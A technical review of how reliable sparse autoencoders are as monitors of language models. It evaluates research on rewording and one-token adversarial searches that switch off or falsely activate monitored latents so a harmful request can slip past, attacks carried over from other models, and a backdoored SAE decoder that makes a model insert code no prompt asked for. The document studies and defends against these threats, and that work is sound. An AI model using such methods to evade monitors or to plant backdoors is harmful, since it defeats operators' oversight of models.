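The simplest measure compares the activation vectors for the two texts, by the length of their difference (L2 distance) or by the cosine of the angle between them. A few very large entries can dominate both. For example, the vectors (100, 3, 0) and (100, 0, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.999 and differ by about 4% of their length. Without the first entry, the similarity is 0 and the difference is 141%.

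Real models have such entries, which *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) calls rogue dimensions. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the average cosine similarity between two tokens at the very start of a text was above 0.99, compared with 0.62 and 0.56 for tokens elsewhere. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) found that very large values typically appear in the early layers of models such as GPT and Pythia. They persist through the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, so SAEs at later layers receive them too. Subtracting the average activation vector before measuring removes the part that is the same for every text.

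Distance also ignores direction, although the model is more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) recounts Gurnee's finding that replacing an early activation with its SAE reconstruction changed the next-token predictions more than replacing it with a random vector at the same distance from the original. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) moved step by step from one activation to another and found regions in which the output barely changed, with sharp changes at their boundaries. A short move across a boundary can therefore change the output more than a long move inside a region.

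*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) measures this directly by rotating an activation towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and recording the smallest angle at which the response of later layers passes a threshold. That angle would be a better measure than distance, but finding it takes many runs of the model.

### A probe, and the output

A linear probe is a classifier trained on the activation vector to detect one concept, such as whether a request is harmful. If the probe gives the same answer before and after a rewording, the model probably still represents the concept. Li and colleagues use this check to conclude that their attacks left the models' representations largely intact.

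But a binary linear probe's score depends on only one direction. Gemma 2 2B's activation vectors have 2,304 entries, so they can move any distance along the other 2,303 perpendicular directions without changing the score. For example, requests about growing bacteria and picking locks may both count as harmful. If an attack moved the activation from the first towards the second, a harmfulness probe would still be correct, and the biology latents should switch off. Testing a latent about bacteria therefore requires a probe for bacteria.

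The output distribution avoids the choice of a concept. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities P on the original text and Q on the changed one:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P · ln(P/Q)

If three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 before the change and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 after it, the divergence is 0.027, even though the most likely token is the same.

This measure can miss changes that don't affect the next token. A model may process two texts differently and still give the same answer, and an SAE that shows the difference is working correctly. *Do correct answers have stable latent knowledge support?* (2026) tested 16 models on 4,411 facts and mathematical problems, using 76,766 controlled queries. The stability of the internal representations varied substantially even among answers that were correct at first. Within a model, higher stability generally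 went with higher accuracy on held-out forms of the question. An internal change may therefore be an early sign of a later error, even when the answer stays the same.

### A ratio of relative changes

*Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) had already addressed this problem for classifiers, using explanations that score each input feature by its importance to a prediction. Earlier tests divided the change in the explanation by the change in the input. Agarwal and colleagues objected that an explanation should change where the model's behaviour does. In their toy example, a small network gave a point and its slightly shifted copies the same class, but represented some copies far from the original and close to the other class.

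"Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations" proposed measuring instability by dividing the change in an explanation by the change in the input, the internal representation or the output scores. All of these changes are percentages except the change in output scores. In a comparison of seven explanation methods on three datasets, median instability was lower when dividing by the change in the input than by either of the others.

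Their formula needs one adjustment for SAEs. It computes a percentage change for each entry of the explanation, which means dividing by zero for every latent that was inactive on the original text. Using the length of the whole code avoids this. If f and f′ are the codes, and x and x′ the activation vectors, then:

R = (‖f′ − f‖ / ‖f‖) / max(‖x′ − x‖ / ‖x‖, ε)

Here ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. Suppose four latents have the values 6, 3, 2 and 0 on the original text, which gives a code of length 7:

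| Code after the change | Relative change in code | Relative change in activation | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4, 2.7, 1.8, 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 6, 3, 0, 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4.0 |
| 6, 3, 0, 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.0 |

The second and third rows contain the same swap of latents. The code changed four times as much as the model did in the second row, and by the same amount as the model in the third.

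The same formula works when the text stays fixed and the model changes, for example when a developer stores its weights at lower precision (quantization) or removes some of them (pruning).

A low R doesn't prove that an SAE is good, because an SAE with a constant code scores 0. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) similarly argues that limiting ratios of this kind makes an explanation insensitive to every small change, including those that alter the model's prediction. R is most useful for comparing SAEs on the same activations, alongside a test with unrelated texts.

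### When the ratio misleads

Near a threshold, R can be very large simply because a small change in score switches a latent on or off. The JumpReLU latent from earlier had a threshold of 5.0, so when its score slipped from 5.05 to 4.95, its output fell from 5.05 to 0. If its encoder weights have length 1, the activation vector needs to move by only 0.1 to cause this. With an activation vector of length 100 and a code of length 50, the relative changes are 0.001 and 0.101, so R is 101. If R were computed from raw scores, with the same length of 50, it would be 2.

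ReLU SAEs can't produce arbitrarily large values of R. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) treats pruning as a disturbance of the activations and assumes that the SAE is Lipschitz, meaning that its output can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. This holds for ReLU but not for JumpReLU or TopK, which have jumps that an arbitrarily small change in the input can trigger. For these SAEs, R has no upper limit, and its average over many texts may depend on a few threshold crossings, so the median is safer.

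The ratio is also unreliable when the activation barely moves. If a comma changes the activation by 0.05% and the code by 1%, R is 20, although neither change is likely to matter. Setting ε to 0.01 reduces R to 1. A paper that reports R therefore has to state ε, and it should also report both relative changes so that readers can see whether a high R comes from a large change in the code or a tiny change in the activation.

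Very large entries distort R too. In the example with the vectors (100, 3, 0) and (100, 0, 3), removing the shared entry raises the relative change in the activation from 4% to 141%, which cuts R by a factor of 33.

Swaps between near-duplicate latents also inflate R, because the code changes but the reconstruction doesn't. Replacing f and f′ in the numerator with their reconstructions corrects for this.

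Some evidence suggests that codes and activations move together. In the category rankings of Bolik and colleagues, latent overlap agreed more closely with the activations' cosine similarity than with human ratings. The agreement was incomplete, so the SAEs lost or added some structure.

### Representation redistribution

Mei and Ma call the recurring shift of activity between latents "representation redistribution". Their score starts from the 400 latents with the largest average change, h, and keeps those that respond to most of five variations of one kind of rewording, mostly in the same direction. If n⁺ of the n changes are increases and n⁻ are decreases, recurrence and directional consistency are:

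r = (n⁺ + n⁻) / n

c = max(n⁺, n⁻) / (n⁺ + n⁻)

A latent's recurrence (r) and consistency of direction (c) must both be at least 0.8. Changes of +3, +4, +5, 0 and 0 fail on recurrence (r = 0.6), and changes of +3, +4, +2, −5 and 0 fail on direction (c = 0.75). Changes of +3, +4, +2, +5 and 0 pass both. With these cutoffs, altering any one of the five observations can't reverse a latent's recorded direction. The score is the average h of up to 20 of the largest latents that pass.

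The 27 public SAEs came from GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B, three sizes of Gemma 3, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how the six kinds of rewording change the sentence "Maya bought two tickets for the jazz concert at the downtown theater", along with the average effect on the active set over all the prompts:

| Rewording | Example | Jaccard similarity | Active latents lost |
|---|---|---|---|
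| Irrelevant context | A sentence about an office window comes first | 0.38 | 47% |
| Distracting context | A note to ignore a remark about bicycles comes first | 0.36 | 49% |
| Instruction wrapper | "Restate and answer this same request:" comes first | 0.39 | 45% |
| Format wrapper | "Prompt:" comes first | 0.38 | 48% |
| Punctuation | A comma follows "tickets" | 0.69 | 19% |
| Word substitution | "Olivia" replaces "Maya" | 0.78 | 13% |

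As a group, the context and wrapper changes scored higher than the two local edits in every SAE and, after averaging over SAEs, for all 1,000 prompts. For 997 of those prompts, each of the four context and wrapper changes scored higher than both local edits.

Some rewordings add a whole sentence and others a comma, and Mei and Ma don't place them on a common scale. Within each kind of rewording, stronger versions tended to produce larger scores. The median correlation between strength and score was 0.95 for punctuation, 0.74 for irrelevant context and 0.50 for format wrappers. Differences in the amount of change probably explain part of the gap between the groups.

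Surprisingly, the only edit in the table that changes what the sentence claims, replacing "Maya" with "Olivia", has the smallest effect. But Mei and Ma read the code on a phrase that doesn't include the name, so the result is little evidence of how the latents on the name itself respond.

The score doesn't account for how much the activation vector changed, so a high value doesn't show that the latents changed more than the model did. One diagnostic suggests that the model's activations did change. In Pythia, where added sentences had an especially strong effect, Mei and Ma blocked the later tokens' attention to the added text. The response to irrelevant context fell to 5.5% of its original size, and the response to distracting context fell to 9.6%. Most of the change must therefore have come from information that the model carried from the added text into the phrase. An SAE that ignored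 this information would have missed a real change in the activations, although a reader interested only in the concert tickets would prefer an SAE that ignored it.

### Do the changed latents affect a decision?

The second half of the study uses a practical test instead of the distance between activations. Mei and Ma trained two linear readouts to classify prompts as harmful or benign from the latents, one at layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B and the other at layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B. They used 1,800 prompts, half of them harmful, and set aside 300 for the final test. Training pushed most weights to zero, leaving 415 latents in use for Gemma and 862 for Llama. They then froze the readouts and reworded the test prompts.

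A linear readout makes the effect of each latent exact. Let w_i be the weight of latent i and a_i its value, divided by its typical size on the training prompts. The score is s = Σ w_i·a_i + b, and the readout calls a prompt harmful if s exceeds a threshold t. With y = 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for benign ones, the decision margin is:

m = y · (s − t)

This is the readout's distance from a wrong decision, and is separate from the margin of an individual latent. Rewording the prompt changes it by exactly:

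m′ − m = y · Σ w_i · (a_i′ − a_i)

Suppose three latents change on a harmful prompt:

| Latent | Weight | Change in value | Contribution to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| B | −0.5 | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| C | 0.05 | +4.0 | +0.2 |

The margin falls by 1.3. Latent C changed the most but affected the margin least. If the original margin was 1.5, it is now 0.2 and the decision stays the same. If it was 1.0, the readout now classifies the prompt as benign.

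The selected latents contributed much more than others of similar weight (0.240 against 0.022 in Gemma, 0.370 against 0.022 in Llama), but this is less impressive than it sounds. When weights match, latents chosen for their large changes will contribute more as long as the changes recur. The selected latents also passed a harder test by contributing more than the latents with the largest weights (0.110 in Gemma, 0.188 in Llama), even though the redistribution score used to select them doesn't use the weights.

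The selected latents, at most 20 per case, accounted for 43% of the total absolute contribution in Gemma and 56% in Llama. Latents selected for a different kind of rewording still accounted for 33% and 44%, so a large part of the effect isn't specific to one kind of rewording. Selecting the latents that contributed most to the readout on a few trial rewordings captured 94% and 92%, but this requires knowing the readout in advance.

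The size of the latent changes was a poor guide to wrong decisions. These are the results for Llama, with the size of the latent change scaled so that the average of the six is 1:

| Rewording | Latent change | Average loss of margin | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distracting context | 1.39 | 0.49 | 9.5% |
| Irrelevant context | 1.18 | −0.03 | 7.5% |
| Instruction wrapper | 1.16 | 0.00 | 7.8% |
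| Format wrapper | 1.01 | 0.03 | 6.9% |
| Word substitution | 0.70 | 0.12 | 5.5% |
| Punctuation | 0.57 | 0.46 | 7.1% |

Punctuation changed the latents least but caused the second-largest loss of margin. An average loss near zero can also hide losses for some prompts and gains for others. In Gemma, context and wrappers reduced the margin more than local edits did for benign prompts, and less for harmful prompts. One would expect this pattern if the added text pushed scores towards "harmful" in general, causing more false alarms and fewer misses.

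### Predicting which decisions will fail

Mei and Ma asked whether the changes on five trial rewordings of a prompt could predict failures on ten others. They counted a failure as recurrent if the readout was wrong on at least two of the ten. To predict the risk, they subtracted the selected latents' average effect on the five trial rewordings from the original margin, and took a smaller result to mean a higher risk.

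They scored predictions by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure ranks as riskier than a randomly chosen non-failure. Suppose three prompts that fail have predicted margins of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.4, and four that don't fail have margins of 0.9, 1.1, 2.0 and 3.0. The failure has the lower margin, and so ranks as riskier, in 10 of the 12 possible pairs of a failure and a non-failure, so the AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83. Random ranking gives 0.5 on average and perfect ranking gives 1.

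| Ranking prompts by | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original margin only | 0.863 | 0.901 |
| Effect of the selected latents only | 0.753 | 0.735 |
| Original margin minus that effect | 0.935 | 0.958 |
| Original margin minus the effect of all latents | 0.965 | 0.964 |

The original margin is the better single predictor and requires no rewording. The changes in the latents still add information, and about 20 of them perform nearly as well as the full readout.

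AUROC doesn't depend on how common failures are, so a high value can come with many false alarms. Reviewing the riskiest 20% of cases by this prediction would have caught 89% of Gemma's errors. But the published rates imply that only about 3.4% of decisions were errors, so roughly 85% of the reviewed decisions would have been correct. Ranking cases by the size of the latent changes alone caught 18.8% of the errors, about the same as choosing at random.

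An AUROC also applies only to text like the test data. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), one latent scored 0.99 at a classification task on familiar data and 0.64 on data from a different distribution. Mei and Ma tested on ten new rewordings, but these came from the same templates as the five trial ones.

A working monitor would do worse than these results suggest, for two further reasons. The calculation uses the true label of each prompt, which a monitor doesn't have. Mei and Ma also kept only prompts that the readout had classified correctly before any rewording, so the ranking predicts which correct decisions will become wrong but can't flag the harmful prompts that the readout missed from the start. Those made up 23% of the harmful test prompts in Gemma and 33% in Llama.

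The readout is also a fixed classifier, separate from the language model. Resetting the selected latents to their original values reversed about 72% of the errors in both models, but Mei and Ma reset them only in the readout's input. This didn't change the language model's activations or anything it would have written. Testing whether the same latents affect the model's own behavior, such as whether it refuses a harmful request, would require writing the restored values back into the model and letting it continue from there.

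## The user as adversary

A user who suspects that a monitor reads a model's latents may choose every word to fool the readout, which Mei and Ma did not try to do with their rewordings.

The adversarial user controls only the prompt. The operator picks the model, the SAE and the labels, and may add text around the prompt. The user may want to keep certain latents inactive, such as the pathogen latents when asking how to grow a pathogen. The user may also want to activate a latent falsely. A monitor might let a question about drug doses through if a latent for clinical work is active, and a user who wants reviewers to stop trusting their alarms could set off as many as possible. The most ambitious aim is to make the whole list of active latents resemble the list for another text, which would mislead an analyst who reads all the labels.

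A real user can change more than one token, and can even rewrite the whole prompt, as long as the model still understands it well enough to give them what they want. A useful attack therefore has to mislead the monitor while still getting the model to fulfill the original request. For example, replacing a question about pathogens with one about gardening leaves the pathogen latents at zero, but the answer doesn't give the user the information they wanted.

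The strongest published attacks also need white-box access, because they use gradients through the model and the SAE. Anyone can get this access to Gemma 2 and its public SAEs by downloading the weights. A customer of a commercial chat service doesn't have it, and probably doesn't know which layer or latents a monitor reads, so they have to rely on trial and error or on attacks made for a different model.

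### One token, two goals, two levels

Li, Srinivas, Bhalla and Lakkaraju published the main measurement of this threat in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference. An earlier version, *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025), has a different set-up, so its numbers are not interchangeable with those in the final version.

The attacks either move a text's code away from the original (untargeted) or towards the code of an unrelated text (targeted). Each can act on the whole list of strongest latents or on one latent:

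| | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Whole list | Lower the overlap with the original's strongest latents | Raise the overlap with the unrelated text's strongest latents |
| One latent | Switch off one of the original's strongest latents, or switch on one of its weakest | Switch on a latent that is strong on the unrelated text and off on the original, or the reverse |

The targeted column contains all three of the user's aims. The search looks for the token that best achieves the chosen goal, limited only to replacing one token or adding one at the end. Li and colleagues run it separately for every position and average the results.

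Li and colleagues tested JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 2B (16,000 and 65,000 latents) and Gemma 2 9B (16,000 and 131,000 latents), and a TopK SAE for Llama 3 8B (131,000 latents). Their four datasets pair harmful requests with harmless ones, business headlines with sports headlines, positive film reviews with negative ones, and sentences about art with sentences about science. Each combination of dataset, model and SAE has its own 200 pairs, chosen for the low starting overlap described earlier, so small differences between SAEs could come from differences in the texts.

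In one evaluation, the sparse code is read at the end of a phrase appended to every text. The stated reason is that an activation vector holds both the meaning of the text and the model's prediction of the next token, and the added words make the model sum up the sentence at that point. If a monitor instead reads every token, a user who wants to hide a latent has to keep it off at every token, but can cause a false alarm by activating it at just one.

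### What one token did

In the main results, for layer 30 of Gemma 2 9B, one token reduced the overlap with the original list from 100% to between 20% and 30%. Targeted attacks nearly doubled the overlap with the unrelated text. Attacks could switch over 60% of the chosen latents, and about 90% when the aim was to switch them off. These percentages must come from the targeted tests, because untargeted attempts to switch on a text's weakest latents consistently failed. Dead latents probably explain those failures, so the failures are weak evidence about the latents a monitor would watch. The other models and datasets showed similar trends.

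An overlap of 20% to 30% needs a baseline, and the first version supplies one. For sentences about art and science, Li and colleagues gave the overlap between unrelated texts at several layers, as well as the fall in overlap after they added one token to a text. Subtracting that fall from 100% gives the last column:

| Model and layer | Two unrelated texts | A text and its attacked version |
|---|---|---|
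| Llama 3 8B, layer 10 | 41.7% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 20 | 32.4% | 10.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 30 | 21.4% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 10 | 47.2% | 21.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 36.1% | 17.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 30 | 30.1% | 14.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 40 | 15.7% | 6.3% |

At every layer, the attacked text's active latents overlapped with the original's less than half as much as an unrelated text's did. The attack must therefore have displaced many of the latents that almost any text activates, so it did more than replace one topic with another.

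The search by Li and colleagues also switched off high-ranking latents. In the eight deactivation examples they print, the latents ranked between 3rd and 16th on the original text, and all fell below 1,000th place. In their four activation examples, latents rose from below 8,000th place into the top 22. By contrast, three of the latents that Huang and colleagues print as examples of loss under paraphrase ranked 128th, last in an active set of 128. These are showcase examples, but they suggest that a wide margin, which protects a latent well against paraphrase, offers much less protection against a search.

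Averages over positions understate what a user can do, possibly by a lot. In the first version, replacing one token switched off one of a text's strongest latents in roughly 28% to 34% of attempts. This could mean that about 30% of the latents are vulnerable at every position and the rest at none. It could also mean that every latent is vulnerable at about 30% of the positions, in which case a user who chooses the position succeeds every time. The published averages are consistent with both cases.

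### Ordinary synonyms

The synonym test described earlier, which involves no search, gave these averages:

| Model and SAE width | Overlap with the original | Chosen latents that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 16,000 | 73.4% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 65,000 | 70.9% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 | 71.5% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 | 68.7% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B, 131,000 | 66.2% | 0% |

Unrelated texts shared about 30% of their strongest latents at layer 30 of Gemma 2 9B. With that baseline, the adjusted overlap for the fourth row is (0.687 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30), or 0.55, so a harmless synonym removed nearly half of the overlap specific to the text. This figure is rough because the baseline comes from the first version of the study.

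The zeros in the last column are less reassuring than they look because the chosen latents were the strongest and weakest on each text, which are the least likely to flip under a small change. The 30% that dropped out of the list came from the latents in between, and a monitor could easily rely on one of those.

The overlap between a text and its own synonym version is also a benchmark for how well a targeted attack imitates another text. Li and colleagues estimate that the best imitations fell about 15 points short of it. If the overlap with the target starts at 0.28 and ends at 0.55, and a synonym version of the target would reach 0.70, the attack covers 0.27 of a possible 0.42, or about 64%. An analyst would see many of the target's labels, along with some that don't belong to it.

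### Does this make the SAE fragile?

Li and colleagues conclude that SAE representations are fragile, meaning that the code changes while the model's own representation stays largely intact. Their evidence that the model's representation stays intact comes mainly from linear probes. For each model and dataset, they trained a probe on the activations to detect one concept: harmfulness, business news, positive sentiment, or art and the humanities. Every probe was at least 90% accurate on the original texts. They then ran each probe on 600 attacked texts and counted how many more times it missed the concept.

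The increase ranged from 0 to 4.5 percentage points over the twelve combinations and averaged 1.2. The average was 2.4 points for Gemma 2 2B, 0.7 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.6 for Llama 3 8B. Even the largest increase, for sentiment in Gemma 2 2B, amounts to about 27 more misses in 600 texts.

A harmful request still registered as harmful in the activations almost every time. This is important for the user because it is some evidence that the request survived the attack. It isn't proof, since Li and colleagues did not test whether the model would have given a useful answer.

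The probe check is weaker evidence about the SAE. As discussed above, a probe for one broad concept cannot detect most movements of the activation vector. More importantly, the search targeted only the SAE, not the probe.

In the study, replacing one token with a synonym flipped none of the chosen latents, but a one-token change found by a search aimed at those latents flipped up to about 90% of them. The probe was tested only on tokens optimised for a different target, so its 1.2 points should be compared with the 0% for synonyms. On that comparison, the strongest latents were as stable as the probe. A fair test would run the same search with the same budget against the probe, or against a readout that detects the same concept from the latents.

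A probe may also be vulnerable. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) evaluated 38 ways of reading harmfulness from activations on 15 models. At the same rate of false alarms, the monitors caught fewer harmful prompts than the models' own refusals did, and they failed when harmful requests used persuasive framing. This shows that users can mislead a probe on raw activations too, although the paper didn't test a one-token attack.

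The search also doesn't check whether a new token preserves the text's meaning, so some of the change in the SAE's code may be correct. In Li and colleagues' printed examples, the new token sometimes replaces the noun a headline is about or the main verb of a request, and it is often a stray identifier from computer code.

Their case study of individual latents is better evidence of a real fault. They took latents with clear meanings from Neuronpedia, along with the texts that activate them most, and read the code at the activating token without the added ending. One of these latents is active on words such as "hurled" and "fled". Changing an earlier word switched it off at "hurled", even though "hurled", the word it seemed to track, was still in the sentence. However, the printed examples cover only two latents, and the altered sentence no longer made sense.

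How far the activations moved is the crux, and the search itself gives a reason to suspect that they moved a lot. When the aim is to change the whole list, the search looks for a token that makes the raw scores as different as possible from the original's. With h and h′ as the activation vectors before and after the attack, the raw scores change by:

W_enc (h′ − h)

The scores can change only if the activation changes. A small change in the activation could still change the scores a lot if the encoder strongly amplifies a few directions. Otherwise, the search favors tokens that move the activation a long way. The loss of latents that even unrelated texts share also suggests a large movement. Reporting the relative change in the activation next to the relative change in the code, as in the ratio R, would show which explanation is right.

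The claim became stronger between the two versions. In the abstract of the first, Li and colleagues wrote that the attacks did not notably affect the models' *outputs*. They had used GPT-4.1-mini to check whether the model's own summary of the text kept the same main topic, and it did in 93% to 100% of the sampled attacks. In one of the exceptions they print, adding three tokens to a sentence about a statue made the model summarize it as being about geometry, so the change in the code correctly reflected a change in how the model interpreted the text.

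The final abstract refers to the models' *activations* instead, based on the probes. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) repeats the finding in that form, describing SAE codes as open to manipulation "without materially changing the underlying language-model activations". But the probes show only that four broad concepts remained detectable, not that the activations were materially unchanged.

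Li and colleagues are more careful in their discussion, where they write that the results "should not be read as a verdict against SAEs". They hope researchers will find ways to denoise the code and isolate the reliable latents, and suggest their attacks could help identify the unreliable ones. This is reasonable, but it is in some tension with their introduction, where they say current SAEs are not robust enough to be reliable monitoring tools.

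If a hostile user can use one token to hide the relevant latents and the request still works, the operator's monitor misses the request whether the problem is in the SAE or the model. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, because a better SAE would not help if the problem is a change in the model's activations.

### Attacks made on another model

A user without access to the monitored model could prepare an attack on an open one. In the first version, Li and colleagues tested attacks made on Llama 3 8B against Gemma 2 9B, and the reverse. They compared only whole lists of latents, because the latents of the two models don't correspond. The transferred attacks kept between half and two thirds of their effect, which they consider a substantial success.

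The share of the attack's effect that transfers to another model is misleading without a baseline. Replacing one token with a token found by searching on another model lowered the overlap with the original by 41 to 44 points, compared with 80 to 85 on the model used for the search. A plain synonym lowered it by about 30 points in the final version, so much of the transferred effect may come from changing any word, although the two set-ups differ and the comparison is loose. Inserting random tokens would be the right control.

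Imitating a chosen text transferred much less well. Li and colleagues report these results as relative increases. One transferred replacement gave a relative increase of 15.8%, but this raised Gemma 2 9B's overlap with the target text only from about 30% to about 35%. In the other direction, the overlap rose from about 32% to 39%. Adding three transferred tokens at the end worked better, raising the overlap from about 30% to 45%.

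So a user without the weights can probably scramble the list but has little control over what replaces it. That may be enough to evade a monitor that looks for a few specific latents, though the transfer tests did not measure this.

The test also omits a likely case, in which the model is public and the operator has trained a private SAE on it. An attack developed with a public SAE for the same model would probably transfer better than one developed on a different model, because the activations would be the same and only the dictionary would differ.

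### Has anyone repeated the result?

As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication of the one-token search. Ladner and Althoff's attack is the closest, but it searches over activation vectors instead of texts.

The finding about ordinary edits has more independent support, from Bolik and colleagues' adjective tests and Huang and colleagues' paraphrase tests, but the size of the effect varies widely. Mei and Ma's word substitutions left a Jaccard similarity of 0.78, which corresponds to an overlap of about 0.88 for sets of equal size, compared with 0.66 to 0.73 for Li and colleagues' synonyms.

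The two studies read the code at different places, which may explain much of this gap. Mei and Ma read it on a phrase that doesn't contain the changed word. Li and colleagues read it where the model is about to sum up the whole sentence, and every word can affect that summary. A monitor's sensitivity to a single word may depend as much on where it reads the code as on which SAE it uses.

### Monitors that read latents

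The best-documented monitor of this kind is in use at the Japanese technology company Rakuten, which built it with the interpretability company Goodfire. It detects names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to Rakuten's AI agents so that Rakuten can filter them out before further processing. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, published by Goodfire in October 2025, describes it as the first known use of SAEs for guardrails in a business.

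A copy of Llama 3.1 8B runs alongside the agents' main model and processes each message. An SAE with 32,768 latents, which Goodfire trained on English and Japanese text, encodes the copy's activations at layer 12. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, then uses the latents at each token to classify whether the token is personal data.

The following results come from the vendor, Goodfire, which trained on synthetic messages because it could not train on customers' real data. On real messages, the classifier that read latents found more of the personal data than those that read raw activations, and its performance dropped less between synthetic and real text. It matched a smaller language model trained specifically for the task when the test required the exact boundaries of each item, but did worse when partial matches counted. Goodfire notes that earlier studies mostly found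 no advantage for SAEs, and suggests that its results may differ because of the large gap between synthetic and real text, the Japanese messages and its relatively small dictionary.

Goodfire's tests cover new data, a second language and mislabelled training examples, but not users who try to get past the monitor. That omission matters less here because people who type their phone number into a chat rarely want to hide it from a filter that protects them. The monitor mainly needs to handle ordinary variation, such as odd formatting or mixed languages, and the move from synthetic to real messages tests some of that directly. Li and colleagues' synonym results are therefore more relevant to this monitor than their adversarial ones.

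*Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (Mallagundla and Patel, 2026) describes a research prototype that goes further in testing the effect of edits. Mallagundla and Patel trained small classifiers to label each token of a model's response with one of seven business topics, such as legal or healthcare. In one design, the classifiers read 1,500 latents, 150 from each of the last ten layers of Gemma 3 1B or 4B. Other designs let the latents vary from token to token.

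Inserting jokes and small talk into the responses, removing a topic or reordering the passages never lowered the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 5 points. In a control that swapped a passage for another on the same topic, the score didn't change.

These edits change far more text than one token, but they do far less damage than one token did to the lists in Li and colleagues' study. This is partly because nobody chose the edits to do damage. The classifiers also use many latents at many tokens, so they can lose some without changing their answer, and most passages kept their original content. The averages leave out some weak points. In one classifier, inserted small talk lowered the precision for general news from 84% to 61%, and another was about as confident when labeling the jokes as when labeling real content.

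The choice of latents mattered more than any of these edits. On the training-style text, the Gemma 3 4B classifier that used the latents with the largest total activation scored 5 points lower than one that used each token's strongest latents. The measure for responses that Gemma wrote was instead the share of tokens labelled with a topic the prompt had asked for, and there the gap was 25 points. Choosing latents by how well they separate the topics closed this gap.

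Mallagundla and Patel also trained the same classifiers on raw activations and found them about as accurate. The advantage of using the SAE was that the classifiers were smaller, with 1.4 to 3.6 million parameters, compared with 7.6 to 20.7 million for those trained on the raw activations of Gemma 3 4B. They did not repeat the editing tests on the raw-activation classifiers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the latents made the monitor more or less robust.

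A guide that Goodfire published in September 2026 recommends against using an SAE when the target concept is known in advance. This applies to most monitors aimed at hostile users, since the operator knows what it wants to catch. Constitutional Classifiers++, which Mallagundla and Patel list as a system that screens for jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), uses a probe on raw activations as a first stage that takes little compute, followed by a larger classifier. If that design is typical, the attacks on latents threaten a kind of monitor that few operators have so far used against users with a reason to evade it.

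## The supplier of data or dictionaries as adversary

A hostile user can attack an SAE only through the prompt, but someone who supplies part of the SAE can tamper with it before it receives any prompts. Many of the studies above relied on outside suppliers for published dictionaries or Neuronpedia labels.

A third party may supply the text for training an SAE, the text from which its labels come, or the finished SAE. A dishonest one could do different damage with each:

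| Supplied item | When the supplier acts | What could change | Measures that would miss it | Measures that could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Before training | Which subjects get a latent of their own | Reconstruction error on similar text, flip rate, overlap | Checking whether a few latents can express a concept known to be in the activations |
| Label text | After training, before anyone reads the latents | A latent's description, but not its activity | Flip rate, overlap, sensitivity | Scoring the labels on text from another source |
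| Finished SAE | Before the download | The encoder, the decoder or both | For a changed decoder: every measure that uses only the code | Comparing reconstructions and model behaviour with those of a trusted copy |

Researchers have demonstrated an attack through a finished SAE. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an attack that poisons an SAE's training text or label text. The only evidence on those two routes is that changing the corpus without malicious intent can produce a different dictionary or different labels.

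### A dictionary with a backdoor

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone hides in a machine-learning system, often so that it appears only when the input contains a particular cue. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon et al., 2026) showed that an SAE can contain a backdoor.

The victim is a practitioner who downloads an SAE for a particular model and layer, perhaps checks its quality, and inserts it into the running model to study or steer the model. The practitioner controls the prompts, the language model and the code that runs it. The adversary has white-box access to the model and the SAE, publishes an altered SAE, and can do nothing after the download.

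In this set-up, the SAE's reconstruction replaces the model's own activation at one layer, from the last token of the prompt onwards. Ahlers and colleagues altered only the decoder's matrix of directions and the fixed offset it adds, leaving the encoder and the language model's weights unchanged. They intended the altered SAE to make the model's programs include a harmless statement that prints "Hello World", although no prompt asked for it.

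They tested this on 139 problems from HumanEval, a collection of short programming tasks, which they had kept out of the decoder's training. Without an SAE, or with the original one, the models never added the statement. With the altered SAE, they usually did:

| Model and SAE type | Layers tested | Programs with the statement: median (range) over layers | Change in tasks solved, compared with the original SAE |
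|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, JumpReLU | 34 | 92.4% (84.2–98.6%) | −1.4 points |
| Qwen3 1.7B, TopK | 28 | 87.8% (66.9–95.0%) | −0.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, JumpReLU | 32 | 88.1% (50.4–97.8%) | +12.2 points |

The last column is the median over layers. A practitioner who tested the Llama SAEs on coding tasks would generally have preferred the altered ones. The model solved 67.6% of the tasks on its own, a median of 20.1% with the original SAEs, and 33.8% with the altered ones. Ahlers and colleagues had trained the decoder on programs that the unmodified model wrote, which probably repaired some of the damage the original SAEs caused.

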